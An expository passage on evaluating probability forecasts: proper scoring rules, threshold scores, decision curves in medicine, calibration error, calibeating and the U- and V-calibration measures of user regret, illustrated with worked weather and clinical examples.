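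Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would not protect the user with a threshold of 0.1. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 when the event happens, but the forecaster can avoid this by saying 0.05 instead of 0 and 0.95 instead of 1. The average logarithmic penalty is then 0.640, against 0.693 for the base rate, and the user places the same bets as before and loses just as much.

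### Why no bounded rule escapes

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every proper rule ℓ with bounded penalties, there are records on which the forecaster does as well as the base rate under ℓ but has regret proportional to T under some other proper rule.

The proof again uses an event that happens half the time and a forecaster who says only 0 or 1, but now the forecaster is wrong in a fraction f of the rounds. The curve ℓ(p), the expected penalty of an honest forecaster, gives the penalties for right and wrong forecasts, and the forecaster's average penalty works out as

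(ℓ(0) + ℓ(1))/2 + f × (ℓ′(0) − ℓ′(1))/2.

If f, the fraction of forecasts that are wrong, is 0, the average penalty is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. The curve is concave, so at 0.5 it is higher than that line, unless the curve is itself straight, in which case the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast and every forecaster ties with the base rate. As f grows, the penalty rises steadily, and at some f it equals ℓ(0.5), the average penalty for forecasting the base rate. For the Brier score, the formula reduces to f and ℓ(0.5) is 0.25, so a forecaster who is wrong a quarter of the time ties with the base rate.

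Kleinberg and colleagues then slice the top off the curve. The new curve follows the old one near 0 and 1 but never rises more than a small amount ε above the straight line between the ends. Our forecaster reports only 0 and 1, where the curve hasn't changed, so the penalties stay the same. The base rate forecaster reports 0.5, where the curve is now much lower. Under the new rule the forecaster's regret per round is

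ℓ(0.5) − (ℓ(0) + ℓ(1))/2 − ε.

With the Brier score and ε = 0.01, that is 0.24.

Slicing the curve moves all the weight from the middle thresholds towards the ends. With ε = 0.01, only users with thresholds within about 0.01 of 0 or 1 still count, and they suffer most from a false certainty. Under the original Brier score, gains for users in the middle offset these losses. If the forecaster is right slightly more often, the tie under the original rule becomes a win, but the harm to users with thresholds near 0 or 1 hardly changes.

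Beating the base rate guarantees nothing to an individual user, but in this family of examples a Brier score close to zero limits the harm to everyone. A forecaster who is wrong in a fraction f of the rounds has a Brier score of f, and only users with thresholds below f or above 1 − f do worse than they would with the base rate. If f is 0.01, few users are affected, and none has a regret above 0.01 per round under their threshold score.

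### How rules come to disagree

All proper rules rank the true probabilities first, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1, and the two forecasts are 0.01 and 0.2. The expected Brier penalty exceeds that of a 0.1 forecast by 0.0081 for the 0.01 forecast and by 0.01 for the 0.2 forecast, so the lower forecast scores better. Under the logarithmic score, the excess is 0.144 for 0.01 and 0.037 for 0.2, so the higher forecast scores better. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) contains a similar reversal for forecasts of how a whole divides into three parts.

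The reversal occurs because the report of 0.01 misleads only users with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1, while the report of 0.2 misleads only those with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2, so each forecaster is better for some users. If both had erred in the same direction, say with 0.2 and 0.3, the closer report would have been at least as good for every user. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this property order sensitivity and prove it for each threshold separately, so it also holds for any mixture of thresholds.

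Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which a ranking of two forecasters by one rule holds under every rule. One forecaster must know everything the other knows, both must use models of the correct form, and neither model may contain errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the rule, even with unlimited data for the comparison.

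Two forecasters who honestly report what they know can break the first condition. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster with a rare but conclusive signal says 0 on 10 percent of days, 1 on another 10 percent and 0.5 on the rest. A forecaster with a weak daily signal says 0.3 on half of the days and 0.7 on the other half. All of these probabilities are correct given what each forecaster knows. The rare signal has the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.21. But a user with a threshold of 0.5 gets the right answer on 70 percent of days with the daily signal and on only 60 percent with the rare one. The organiser, whose threshold is 0.3, can skip the marquee on the days when the rare signal rules out rain. The daily signal never falls below 0.3, so it doesn't help the organiser. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whom the quadratic and spherical scores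 rank differently.

Patton's own examples come mostly from economics, where the forecasts are of quantities. The counterpart of a proper rule there is a loss that is lowest, on average, when the forecast is the true mean, and squared error is the best known. In one simulation, a crude rule that forecasts no change beats a model of the correct form, with parameters estimated from the last 100 observations, under squared error but does worse under other losses of the same kind. In forecasts of US inflation, Federal Reserve staff beat a panel of professional forecasters under squared error, and the professionals beat a survey of consumers. That order changes under losses that punish overprediction or underprediction more heavily. Patton concludes that sensitivity to the choice of loss is "the norm, not the exception".

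### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

Every proper rule is a mixture of threshold scores, so an evaluator can compare two forecasters under all proper rules by comparing them at each threshold. If one forecaster's expected loss is no higher than the other's at any threshold, it is no higher under any proper rule. In that case, Ehm and colleagues say the first forecaster dominates the second. They plot average loss against the threshold in what they call a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in the 1970s.

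The forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time has an average threshold score of −0.3 at every v, because the effects of v on the rewards for correct forecasts and the penalties for wrong ones cancel out. Always forecasting the base rate of 0.5 gives an average score of −|0.5 − v|.

| Threshold v | Forecaster | Base rate | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.3 | −0.47 | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
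| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The forecaster beats the base rate for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 and loses to it outside that range. The area between the two curves is 0.09 within the range and 0.02 on each side of it. Subtracting the two outer areas from the middle one gives 0.05, which equals the forecaster's lead in Brier score. Ehm and colleagues use threshold scores half this size, so the area under one of their curves is half the Brier score.

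To check every threshold, the evaluator only has to compare the curves at the probabilities that the two forecasters used, and just below each of them, because the gap between the curves changes linearly between neighbouring forecasts in the record.

Dominance is rare in practice. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. A clearer case of dominance came from 186 quarters of US data, in which a panel of professional forecasters and a statistical model based on interest rates each gave the probability of a recession in the current quarter. The panel had the lower loss at every threshold, partly because its members knew about events within the quarter, which the model didn't take into account.

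Even there, the 95 percent confidence bands excluded a tie only at low thresholds. These bands apply to one threshold at a time, so an evaluator who looks along the whole curve has more than a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference somewhere by luck. The diagram is also sensitive to single events at its ends. Users with a tiny threshold who act on the base rate take the precaution every time and lose almost nothing by it, so one missed event can put a forecaster behind. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) presents a test of whether one forecast beats another over all the suitable losses together. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) offers tests that also work for Murphy diagrams, and its simulations show that existing methods become unreliable as the number of loss functions compared grows.

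If the curves cross, the diagram shows which users gain and which lose but doesn't establish an overall winner. To avoid this problem, Patton would have the evaluator announce one specific loss before anyone makes a forecast. Patton argues that averaging over several losses could hide a forecaster's real advantage under one of them. Announcing the loss also helps forecasters whose models can't match reality. In Patton's example, a forecaster fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The best line has a slope of 1, 2 or 4 depending on which of three legitimate losses the evaluator uses, so the forecaster needs to know the loss to choose the line. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the data can manipulate the ranking.

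Ehm and colleagues agree that evaluators who pay forecasters should disclose the rule. But they note that a national weather centre serves many communities, whose costs may be unknown or confidential. If the evaluator announces one loss, forecasters learn which users to favour, and the evaluator has no good basis for that choice.

### Decision curves in medicine

Doctors face a version of this problem whenever a model predicts a patient's risk and someone has to decide on treatment. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves, which plot a quantity called net benefit against the threshold. If n patients have the test and v is the threshold for treatment,

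net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × v/(1 − v),

where a true positive is a treated patient who has the disease and a false positive is a treated patient who doesn't. A threshold of 5 percent means that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, so each unnecessary treatment counts for 1/19 of a correct one.

Flores and colleagues show that net benefit is the threshold loss in another form. If the loss is v for an unnecessary treatment and 1 − v for a missed case, then net benefit equals the share of patients with the disease minus the average loss divided by 1 − v. The two measures therefore rank models identically at any one threshold. An evaluator can read regret from a decision curve by plotting the lines for treating everyone and treating no one on the same graph. A user who acts on the base rate treats everyone if the base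 rate is above the threshold and no one if it is below, so the forecasts hurt this user wherever the better of the two lines is above the model's curve. For example, at a threshold of 0.1, the forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time has a net benefit of 0.389, compared with 0.444 for treating everyone.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) uses net benefit to criticise the Brier score. Its main example is a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20 percent of patients. Missing the spread is much worse than an unneeded operation. One test detects 50 percent of patients with spread and correctly clears 95 percent of those without it, and the other detects 95 percent and clears 50 percent. The Brier scores below treat a positive result as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as a forecast of 0.

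| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that misses half the cases | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Test that detects 95% of cases | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

For a patient with a threshold of 5 percent, the strategy with the best Brier score is worse than treating everyone. Replacing the 0 and 1 with the disease rates among patients with each result narrows the gap in Brier scores to 0.117 against 0.139 but doesn't change the ranking. It does make the less sensitive test harmless for this patient, who would have the operation whatever the result because the disease rate is about 12 percent even after a negative result.

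Assel and colleagues report that net benefit picked the right test or model in all their scenarios. But they had already specified in each scenario whether missing a case was worse than a false positive, and then evaluated net benefit at a threshold that matched. They acknowledge that the method builds in clinical judgment. For patients with thresholds above 20 percent, the Brier score ranks the two tests correctly, because the tests tie at 20 percent and the less sensitive one has the lower loss at every higher threshold.

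Averaging net benefit also needs care when patients value outcomes differently. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about living with the side effects of treatment. Net benefit measures everything in units of the gain from treating a sick patient. That gain is smaller for patients who mind the side effects more, so an average over these patients mixes units. The weight on a false positive, v/(1 − v), also grows without limit as the threshold v approaches 1, so the forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time has an average net benefit of minus infinity over the full range of thresholds.

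### Averaging over a plausible range

To use the range-limited Brier score that Flores and colleagues propose, someone must decide which thresholds are plausible. They think doctors can set the limits with the same reasoning used for decision curves. A threshold is too low if the harm of treatment outweighs any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would demand that much certainty before acting.

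The case study by Flores and colleagues concerns tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Guidelines variously set the risk that justifies it at 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. Flores and colleagues compared two standard regression models with two versions of a machine-learning model, one of which they trained with an internal threshold of 2 percent. Over all thresholds, that version was the worst of the four models, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Between 1.66 and 3 percent it was the best, with an average loss of 0.000545 against 0.000662. They report that small changes to these limits did not affect the ranking, but that the model drops to last as the range widens towards 0 to 1. A woman whose threshold is inside the range is better off with this model on average, but people who use its probabilities for some other decision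 may do badly.

Averaging over a range of thresholds can still hide harm to some users within it. In the lymph node example, Flores and colleagues average over thresholds from 5 to 20 percent, and the more sensitive test ranks first, as Assel and colleagues wanted. But the less sensitive test now ranks above treating everyone, although patients with thresholds below about 11.6 percent would do better if doctors treated everyone. The user with a threshold of 0.1 faced the same problem on a larger scale.

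The order also depends on whether the weight is spread evenly over the thresholds, as in Flores and colleagues' version of the Brier score, or over the thresholds' log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), as in their version of the logarithmic score. Between 5 and 20 percent, the logarithmic version puts more than three times as much weight on the lowest threshold as on the highest. The table gives the average loss per patient when an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of v and a missed case as a loss of 1 − v.

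| Strategy | Even over thresholds | Even over log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Test that detects 95% of cases | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| Test that misses half the cases | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 0.100 | 0.088 |

In one column, the less sensitive test does better than treating everyone, and in the other it does worse, so a range alone doesn't determine the ranking.

Flores and colleagues reran the simulation by Assel and colleagues and found that the average over the range ranked the models in almost the same order as net benefit at 5 percent. This evidence for the method seems weaker than it first appears, because a model that understates risk scored 0.16 in the rerun, better than the 0.17 of the model they label well calibrated. With a million simulated patients and the same information behind both models, a proper rule should not rank them that way, so the "well calibrated" model was probably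 not calibrated in the rerun. Flores and colleagues also note that the average has a clear meaning only if treatment is equally burdensome for sick and healthy patients and a missed case is equally bad at every threshold.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends that medical researchers report the Brier score next to that of a constant forecast at the base rate. It also recommends adding calibration plots and decision curves, because a single number can't describe how a model performs for different decisions.

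A plausible range of thresholds is useful when all the users face the same kind of decision, as the women considering tamoxifen do. But the rain forecast has readers with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.7, and a public forecaster may have others even closer to 0 and 1. If the evaluator can't rule out any threshold, the plausible range is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and averaging evenly over it gives the Brier score again. To protect every user, the evaluator then has to look at the user who does worst instead of an average.

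## Are users safe if they trust a calibrated forecaster?

Calibration protects even the worst-off user, and the evaluator doesn't need to know who that user is. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, on any record of forecasts and outcomes, however the outcomes arose, a user whose utilities lie between −1 and 1 has a regret of at most four times the ECE. If the ECE grows more slowly than the number of rounds, no such user can keep losing a fixed amount per round by trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate.

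### How the ECE limits regret

The proof groups the rounds by forecast value. Suppose the forecaster said p in n rounds and the event happened in a fraction p̂ of them. Under the user's scoring rule ℓ, following the forecast gave an average penalty of (1 − p̂)ℓ(p, 0) + p̂ℓ(p, 1) in these rounds, which is the height at p̂ of the straight line for the report p. Acting on the base rate instead gave an average penalty of at least ℓ(p̂), the height of the curve at p̂, because no report has a lower average penalty than p̂ when the event happens a fraction p̂ of the time. The regret in these rounds is therefore at most n times the gap between the line and the curve at p̂.

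The line and the curve meet at p. When penalties lie between −1 and 1, the slopes of both lie between −2 and 2. Between p and p̂, the line can rise by at most 2|p − p̂| and the curve can fall by at most the same amount, so the gap is at most 4|p − p̂|. But n × |p − p̂| is the difference between the predicted and actual number of events for the forecast p, which is what that forecast contributes to the ECE. Adding up over all the forecast values gives

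regret ≤ 4 × ECE.

(The same argument limits swap regret, the amount a user could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, because it compares the user with someone who knew p̂.)

For some users, regret does reach the full 4 times the ECE. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.5 and the event happens 40 percent of the time. A user bets 1 at even odds in every round, and backs the event when its forecast probability is at least 0.5. This user loses 0.2 per round on average but would have won 0.2 by betting against the event. Per round, the regret is 0.4 and the ECE is 0.1.

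The farmer, the organiser and the picnicker have smaller stakes, with losses between 0 and 1 and a single threshold each, so their regret can't exceed the ECE. On the ten-day record, the ECE was 1 and the picnicker's regret was 0.5. For the forecaster who said only 0 or 1 and was right 80 percent of the time, the ECE is 0.2 per round, which reveals a problem that the good Brier score did not.

How much a user loses from a given miscalibration depends on the shape of their curve. If every forecast is 0.1 away from the frequency behind it, the even-odds bettor can lose 0.4 per round, but a user whose losses follow the Brier score loses 0.1² = 0.01. In 2026 Foster and Hart proved more generally that when a rule's penalties change gradually with the forecast, the average loss from miscalibration is at most proportional to the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. For other bounded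 rules, it is at most proportional to the square root of that average.

### What a calibrated forecaster may leave out

A low ECE limits the harm to users but does not guarantee them any benefit. When it rained every day in the first half of a period and never in the second, the forecaster who was right every day and the one who always said 50 percent were both perfectly calibrated. The organiser would lose an average of 0.3 a day with the 50 percent forecasts and 0.15 with the correct ones, while the picnicker would lose 0.5 and 0.35.

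The Brier score does separate these two forecasters, at 0 and 0.25 per day, because it is the sum of two different quantities:

total Brier score = Σ n(p − p̂)² + Σ n p̂(1 − p̂),

where both sums run over the forecast values. The first sum is the calibration score, which measures how far each forecast is from the frequency behind it. The second is the refinement score, the squared error that would remain if the forecaster had announced the right frequency for each group of days. It is low when the groups are nearly all wet or nearly all dry. On the ten-day record, the split is as follows.

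| Forecast | Days | Frequency of rain | Calibration score | Refinement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Forecasting the base rate of 0.4 every day would give a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 2.4. Sorting the days into two groups therefore lowered the refinement score by 0.4, and forecasting 0.8 where 0.6 was right raised the calibration score by 0.2.

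Meteorologists had worked out this split for the Brier score by the early 1970s, and it holds for every proper rule. The refinement part becomes Σ nℓ(p̂), the height of the curve at each frequency, and the calibration part becomes the gap between line and curve that appeared in the proof. This gives an exact formula for regret:

regret = calibration part − saving from sorting.

The saving is the loss from acting on the base rate minus the refinement part. It can't be negative, because the curve is concave. For the picnicker, the calibration part is 0.5. The saving is zero because it rained on only 60 percent of days even in the wetter group, below the threshold of 0.7. For the organiser, the calibration part is zero and the saving is 0.5. A low ECE keeps the calibration part small for everyone, but gives no information about the saving.

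### Recalibrating a forecaster without losing information

The calibration part of the Brier score is easy to remove in hindsight. On the ten-day record, changing every 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the Brier total from 2.2 to 2.0. But nobody knows that 0.6 is the right number until the tenth day is over. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) ask whether someone who sees each forecast as it comes out, but knows only past outcomes, can achieve the same improvement. They define calibeating as beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's calibration score.

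Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier days with the same forecast. If the forecaster says 0.8 today and it has rained on six of the ten earlier days with a forecast of 0.8, the new forecast is 0.6.

This works because a running average soon becomes almost as good as the final one. On the i-th day with a given forecast, using the running average instead of the final one adds at most 1/i to the total squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically. With N different forecast values over T days, the new Brier total exceeds the old refinement score by at most N(ln(T/N) + 1). For 11 forecast values (0, 10, …, 100 percent) and 10,000 days, this is about 86, or less than 0.01 a day.

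The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the original forecasts. The original forecasts only serve to group days, so they could be labels like "red day" and "blue day" instead of numbers. But they must repeat, because if every forecast is different, each group contains a single day and there is no past frequency to use. The new forecasts may not be calibrated, so Foster and Hart also construct a randomised method whose forecasts are calibrated.

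Foster and Hart proved these results for the Brier score and, with a modified method, for the logarithmic score. In 2026, three groups extended them to other proper rules. The results don't carry over automatically, because a forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score may fail to do so under a different rule. The two calibrated forecasters whom the quadratic and spherical scores rank differently are an example.

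Foster and Hart show that the running average still works for every rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but not for every bounded rule. For example, suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry day, and the original forecaster always gives the same forecast. From the second day on, the running average is below 0.5 before every wet day and exactly 0.5 before every dry day, so a user who takes precautions whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 is wrong every day.

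Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, prove that calibeating is exactly as hard as keeping regret low. For each forecast value, they run a separate copy of a low-regret method on the days with that forecast. Low regret within every group amounts to calibeating because the refinement part is the loss from the best fixed forecast for each group. For the Brier and logarithmic scores, the total loss exceeds the refinement part by order N log T. For bounded proper rules in general, the excess is of order √(NT), and one method achieves this rate for all of them. They also prove that neither rate can be improved.

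A single method can also achieve the logarithmic rate for a large family of rules. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) covers the Brier score, the logarithmic score, the rules in between and every rule whose penalties change gradually. If it has rained on m of n earlier days in a group, the forecast is (m + 1)/(n + 2), as if there had been one more wet day and one more dry day. This keeps the forecast away from 0 and 1, where a single surprise would make the logarithmic penalty infinite.

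Foster and Hart's strongest version is the most useful for decision-makers. It requires the new forecast to be calibrated within every combination of old and new forecasts. For example, on days when the old forecast was 0.8 and the new one is 0.6, it must rain 60 percent of the time. Foster and Hart prove that this version works under every bounded proper rule, and that users with the new forecast lose nothing by ignoring the old one.

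### The price of calibration

A forecaster with no information can guarantee calibration, but only by randomising. If the forecaster's method is not random, an adversary who knows it can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast is then at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain on the days it was given, so the ECE over T days is at least T/2.

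Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, describe how randomising helps a forecaster stay calibrated. Suppose that the days with a forecast of 0.4 have so far included at least one rainy day too few, and the days with a forecast of 0.5 at least one too many. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between the two numbers. If it rains, a forecast of 0.4 lowers the ECE by 0.6 and a forecast of 0.5 raises it by 0.5. If it stays dry, 0.4 raises the ECE by 0.4 and 0.5 lowers it by 0.5. The ECE therefore falls by 0.05 on average whether or not it rains, even though the forecaster knows nothing about the weather.

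Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's 1998 guarantee of O(T^(2/3)) because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper was published seven years after the technical report. Hart's short proof from 1995 shows where the exponent comes from.

Suppose at first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, and so knows the probability of rain each day. The forecaster rounds this probability to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), which adds at most T/(2N) to the ECE. Chance also adds to the ECE. If the forecaster uses each value about T/N times, the number of rainy days for that value differs from the expected number by up to about ½√(T/N), which adds up to ½√(NT) over N values. A larger N reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. The two are equal when N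 = T^(1/3), and their sum is then T^(2/3).

A real forecaster does not need to know the adversary's strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if a player in a finite game has a good reply to each strategy of the opponent, the player also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them. Hart's proof shows that such a forecasting strategy exists but does not construct one. Other researchers have since found simple explicit ones. Over a million rounds, the guarantee is an ECE of at most 10,000, which limits any user's regret to 0.04 per round.

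For more than two decades, the best lower bound on calibration error was √T, which comes from letting a fair coin toss decide each day's outcome. This bound was hard to improve because forecasters can repair past errors by announcing probabilities they don't believe. If it has rained too rarely after forecasts of 0.4 and today's true probability is 0.6, forecasting 0.4 again will tend to reduce the error.

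Qiao and Valiant proved that an adversary can force an ECE of Ω(T^0.528). The adversary chooses later probabilities that make past errors hard to repair. Once the error is large, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, or never again, so that at least half of the error remains.

They reduce the contest to a game on a row of cells, each representing a range of probabilities. A plus in a cell means the event has happened more often than forecast in that range, and a minus means less often. The adversary points to an empty cell, and the forecaster puts a plus or a minus in it. The forecaster also erases minuses to the left of that cell and pluses to its right, which are the errors that today's probability would help repair. The signs left at the end represent lasting errors.

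Dagan and colleagues let the adversary reuse emptied cells. They proved that if the adversary can always keep a fixed share of n signs in a game with n cells and n turns, then T^(2/3) is the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. They then broke the T^(2/3) barrier by finding a strategy for the forecaster that keeps the number of signs well below that share. Their lower bound of Ω(T^0.54389) is higher than Qiao and Valiant's, and it holds even for an adversary who never looks at the forecasts. Such an adversary is a more relevant threat than one who reacts to forecasters, because real weather doesn't react to them.

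Like Hart's argument, the one by Dagan and colleagues does not give a practical algorithm. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives one with an error of the same form. Dai and Fishelson's exponent from October 2026 is still the smallest explicit one. At a million rounds, ignoring constants, it improves on T^(2/3) by only about 5 percent, and the best possible ECE lies between about 1,800 and 9,500. The lower figure, which an adversary can force, is already well above √T = 1,000.

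Calibration takes slightly longer if it must also preserve the quality of an existing forecaster. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) sets two targets: an average ECE of at most ε per round, and squared error at most ε² per round higher than the original forecaster's. Meeting both takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, and no method can improve on that rate. For ε = 0.01, that is about a million rounds.

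### Calibration is more than users need

A low ECE protects every user, but a high ECE doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has lost anything. Kleinberg and colleagues start with a forecaster who says 0.5 in every round, and the event happens in exactly half of the rounds, so the ECE is 0. They then raise the forecast slightly in the rounds when the event happens and lower it slightly in the others, by a different amount each time and never by more than 0.001.

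Each forecast value now appears only once, so each round forms its own group. The event's frequency in each group is therefore 0 or 1, and the forecast is almost 0.5 away from it. The ECE rises from 0 to about T/2. But every forecast has moved towards the outcome, which never increases the penalty under a proper rule, so no user is worse off.

The direction of the changes matters for users. If the forecasts moved away from the outcomes by the same tiny amounts, a user with a threshold of 0.5 would choose the wrong action in every round. If they moved at random, this user would choose at random between two actions that are equally good on average. Users with thresholds below 0.499 or above 0.501 would make the same choices in all three cases. The ECE is about T/2 each time, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether the changes helped a user, hurt one or had no effect.

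Evaluators usually deal with this problem by grouping similar forecasts, such as those between 0.5 and 0.6. Qiao and Zheng (2024) point out that this creates new jumps at the edges of the groups, since a forecast that drops from 0.5 to 0.499 changes groups. They also note that researchers don't agree on how to choose the edges.

Another solution is to replace the groups with weights that vary gradually with the forecast. Small changes to the forecasts then change the measured error only slightly, and Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can meet such a standard without randomising. A forecaster can also guarantee a smaller error by this standard than by ECE. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that the best possible error over T forecasts for one such measure, smooth calibration, is of order √T, even against an adversary who fixes every outcome before the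 first forecast.

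## What is the weakest test that protects every user?

The ECE gives the same score to forecasts that shift slightly towards the outcomes and forecasts that shift slightly away from them, because it counts every mismatch whether or not it changes what anyone does. Kleinberg and colleagues instead measure the harm to users with the U-calibration error, which is a record's largest regret over all proper scoring rules with penalties between −1 and 1. Each user's losses form such a rule if their utilities are between −1 and 1, so the error is the most that any of these users lost by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. It is never negative, because a user with only one available action has zero regret.

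No test weaker than U-calibration protects every user. If the U-calibration error is 50, no user's regret exceeds 50, and some user's regret is 50 or arbitrarily close to it. Any measure that guarantees every user a small regret must therefore be large whenever the U-calibration error is large. For every user's regret to grow more slowly than T, it is necessary and sufficient that the U-calibration error grows more slowly than T.

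### Checking one threshold at a time

The definition calls for a maximum over infinitely many rules, but an evaluator can get within a factor of 2 of it using threshold scores alone. Kleinberg and colleagues define the V-calibration error as the largest regret under any threshold score, and prove that

V-calibration error ≤ U-calibration error ≤ 2 × V-calibration error.

The left-hand inequality holds because threshold scores are bounded proper rules. The right-hand one holds because every bounded proper rule is a straight line plus a mixture of threshold scores whose weights add up to at most 2. The straight line cancels out of the regret, leaving a weighted sum of the regrets at the different thresholds. That sum is at most the total weight times the largest of those regrets.

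The factor of 2 can matter. Suppose the forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80 percent of the time advises a user who, in every round, can accept a sure 0.99, bet on the event or bet against it. A bet wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the user trusts the forecasts, they always bet and earn 0.6 per round on average. If they used the base rate of 0.5 instead, they would take the sure 0.99. The regret is therefore 0.39 per round, and it approaches 0.4 as the sure payment approaches 1. The largest regret under a single threshold score is only 0.2, but this user has two thresholds, one near 0 and one near 1, and incurs regret at both.

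### Reading the error off a record

A user's regret at a threshold v depends only on the rounds in which the forecast and the base rate fall on opposite sides of v, since in all other rounds they lead to the same action. Suppose v is below the base rate. Someone who acts on the base rate then bets on the event every time, and someone who follows the forecasts does the same except when the forecast is below v. Under the threshold score, each of those exceptions costs 2(1 − v) if the event happens and saves 2v if it does not. So

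regret at v = 2(1 − v) × (events with a forecast below v) − 2v × (non-events with a forecast below v).

If v is above the base rate, the exceptions are the rounds with a forecast above v, and

regret at v = 2v × (non-events with a forecast above v) − 2(1 − v) × (events with a forecast above v).

Kleinberg and colleagues state the same formula in terms of fractions instead of counts.

Between two neighbouring forecast values, the counts stay the same and the regret is linear in v. It falls as v rises below the base rate and grows as v rises above it. The evaluator therefore needs to check only the thresholds just above each forecast that is below the base rate and just below each forecast that is above it. For a forecast value r below the base rate, let N be the number of rounds with a forecast of r or less, and M the number of those in which the event happened. The regret just above r is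 then 2(M − rN). For a value r above the base rate, define N and M the same way for forecasts of r or more, and the regret just below r is 2(rN − M). The V-calibration error is the largest of these numbers, or zero if they are all negative. Once the forecasts are sorted, a computer can find it in one pass through the record.

On the ten-day record, the base rate is 0.4. For r = 0.2, N is 5 and M is 1, so the regret is zero. For r = 0.8, N is 5 and M is 3, so the regret is 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, which is the V-calibration error. The U-calibration error is 2.5, the regret of a user with a threshold of 0.8 whose bets win or lose 1 on dry days and 0.25 on wet days.

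For the forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time, half of the forecasts are 0, and the event happens after a fifth of those. With v up to 0.5, the regret per round is 2 × (0.1 − 0.5v) = 0.2 − v, and with v above 0.5 it is v − 0.8. The V-calibration error is therefore 0.2 per round, at thresholds next to 0 and 1. (Kleinberg and colleagues work out the curve for a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time, which gives 0.25 − v and v − 0.75.)

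### Badly wrong but harmless

Some forecasters pass this test with forecasts that nobody would call accurate. Consider again a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. Each morning, a forecaster announces the fraction of earlier days on which it rained, starting with a forecast of 1 on the first day. The forecast stays at 1 throughout the wet half and then drifts down to about 0.5 by the end. Every forecast in the dry half is too high by at least 0.5, and almost none of them appears twice. The ECE is about (T/2) × ln 2, or 0.35 × T. (Kleinberg and colleagues put it at 0.5 × T or more, but only the T/2 dry days contribute, and their errors lie between 0.5 and 1.)

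The V-calibration error is at most 2, however long the period is. On day t of the dry half, the forecast is r = (T/2)/(t − 1). The forecaster said r or more on each of the first t days, and it rained on T/2 of them, so rN − M = rt − T/2 = r, which is at most 1.

Over the picnicker's thousand days, the gains and losses from following the forecasts roughly cancel. The picnicker stays indoors until day 715, which means 215 needless indoor lunches at a loss of 0.7 each, or about 150 in total. Someone who acted on the base rate of 0.5 would have eaten outside every day and got wet 500 times. By staying in on those 500 days, the picnicker gained 0.3 each time, which also comes to 150.

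The table compares the two errors on several records in which the event happens half the time. Each nudged forecast is 0.5 shifted by a tiny amount that differs in each round.

| Forecasts | ECE | V-calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, nudged towards the outcomes | about T/2 | 0 |
| 0.5, nudged at random | about T/2 | of order √T |
| 0.5, nudged away from the outcomes | about T/2 | about T/2 |
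| 0 or 1, right 80 percent of the time | 0.2 × T | 0.2 × T |
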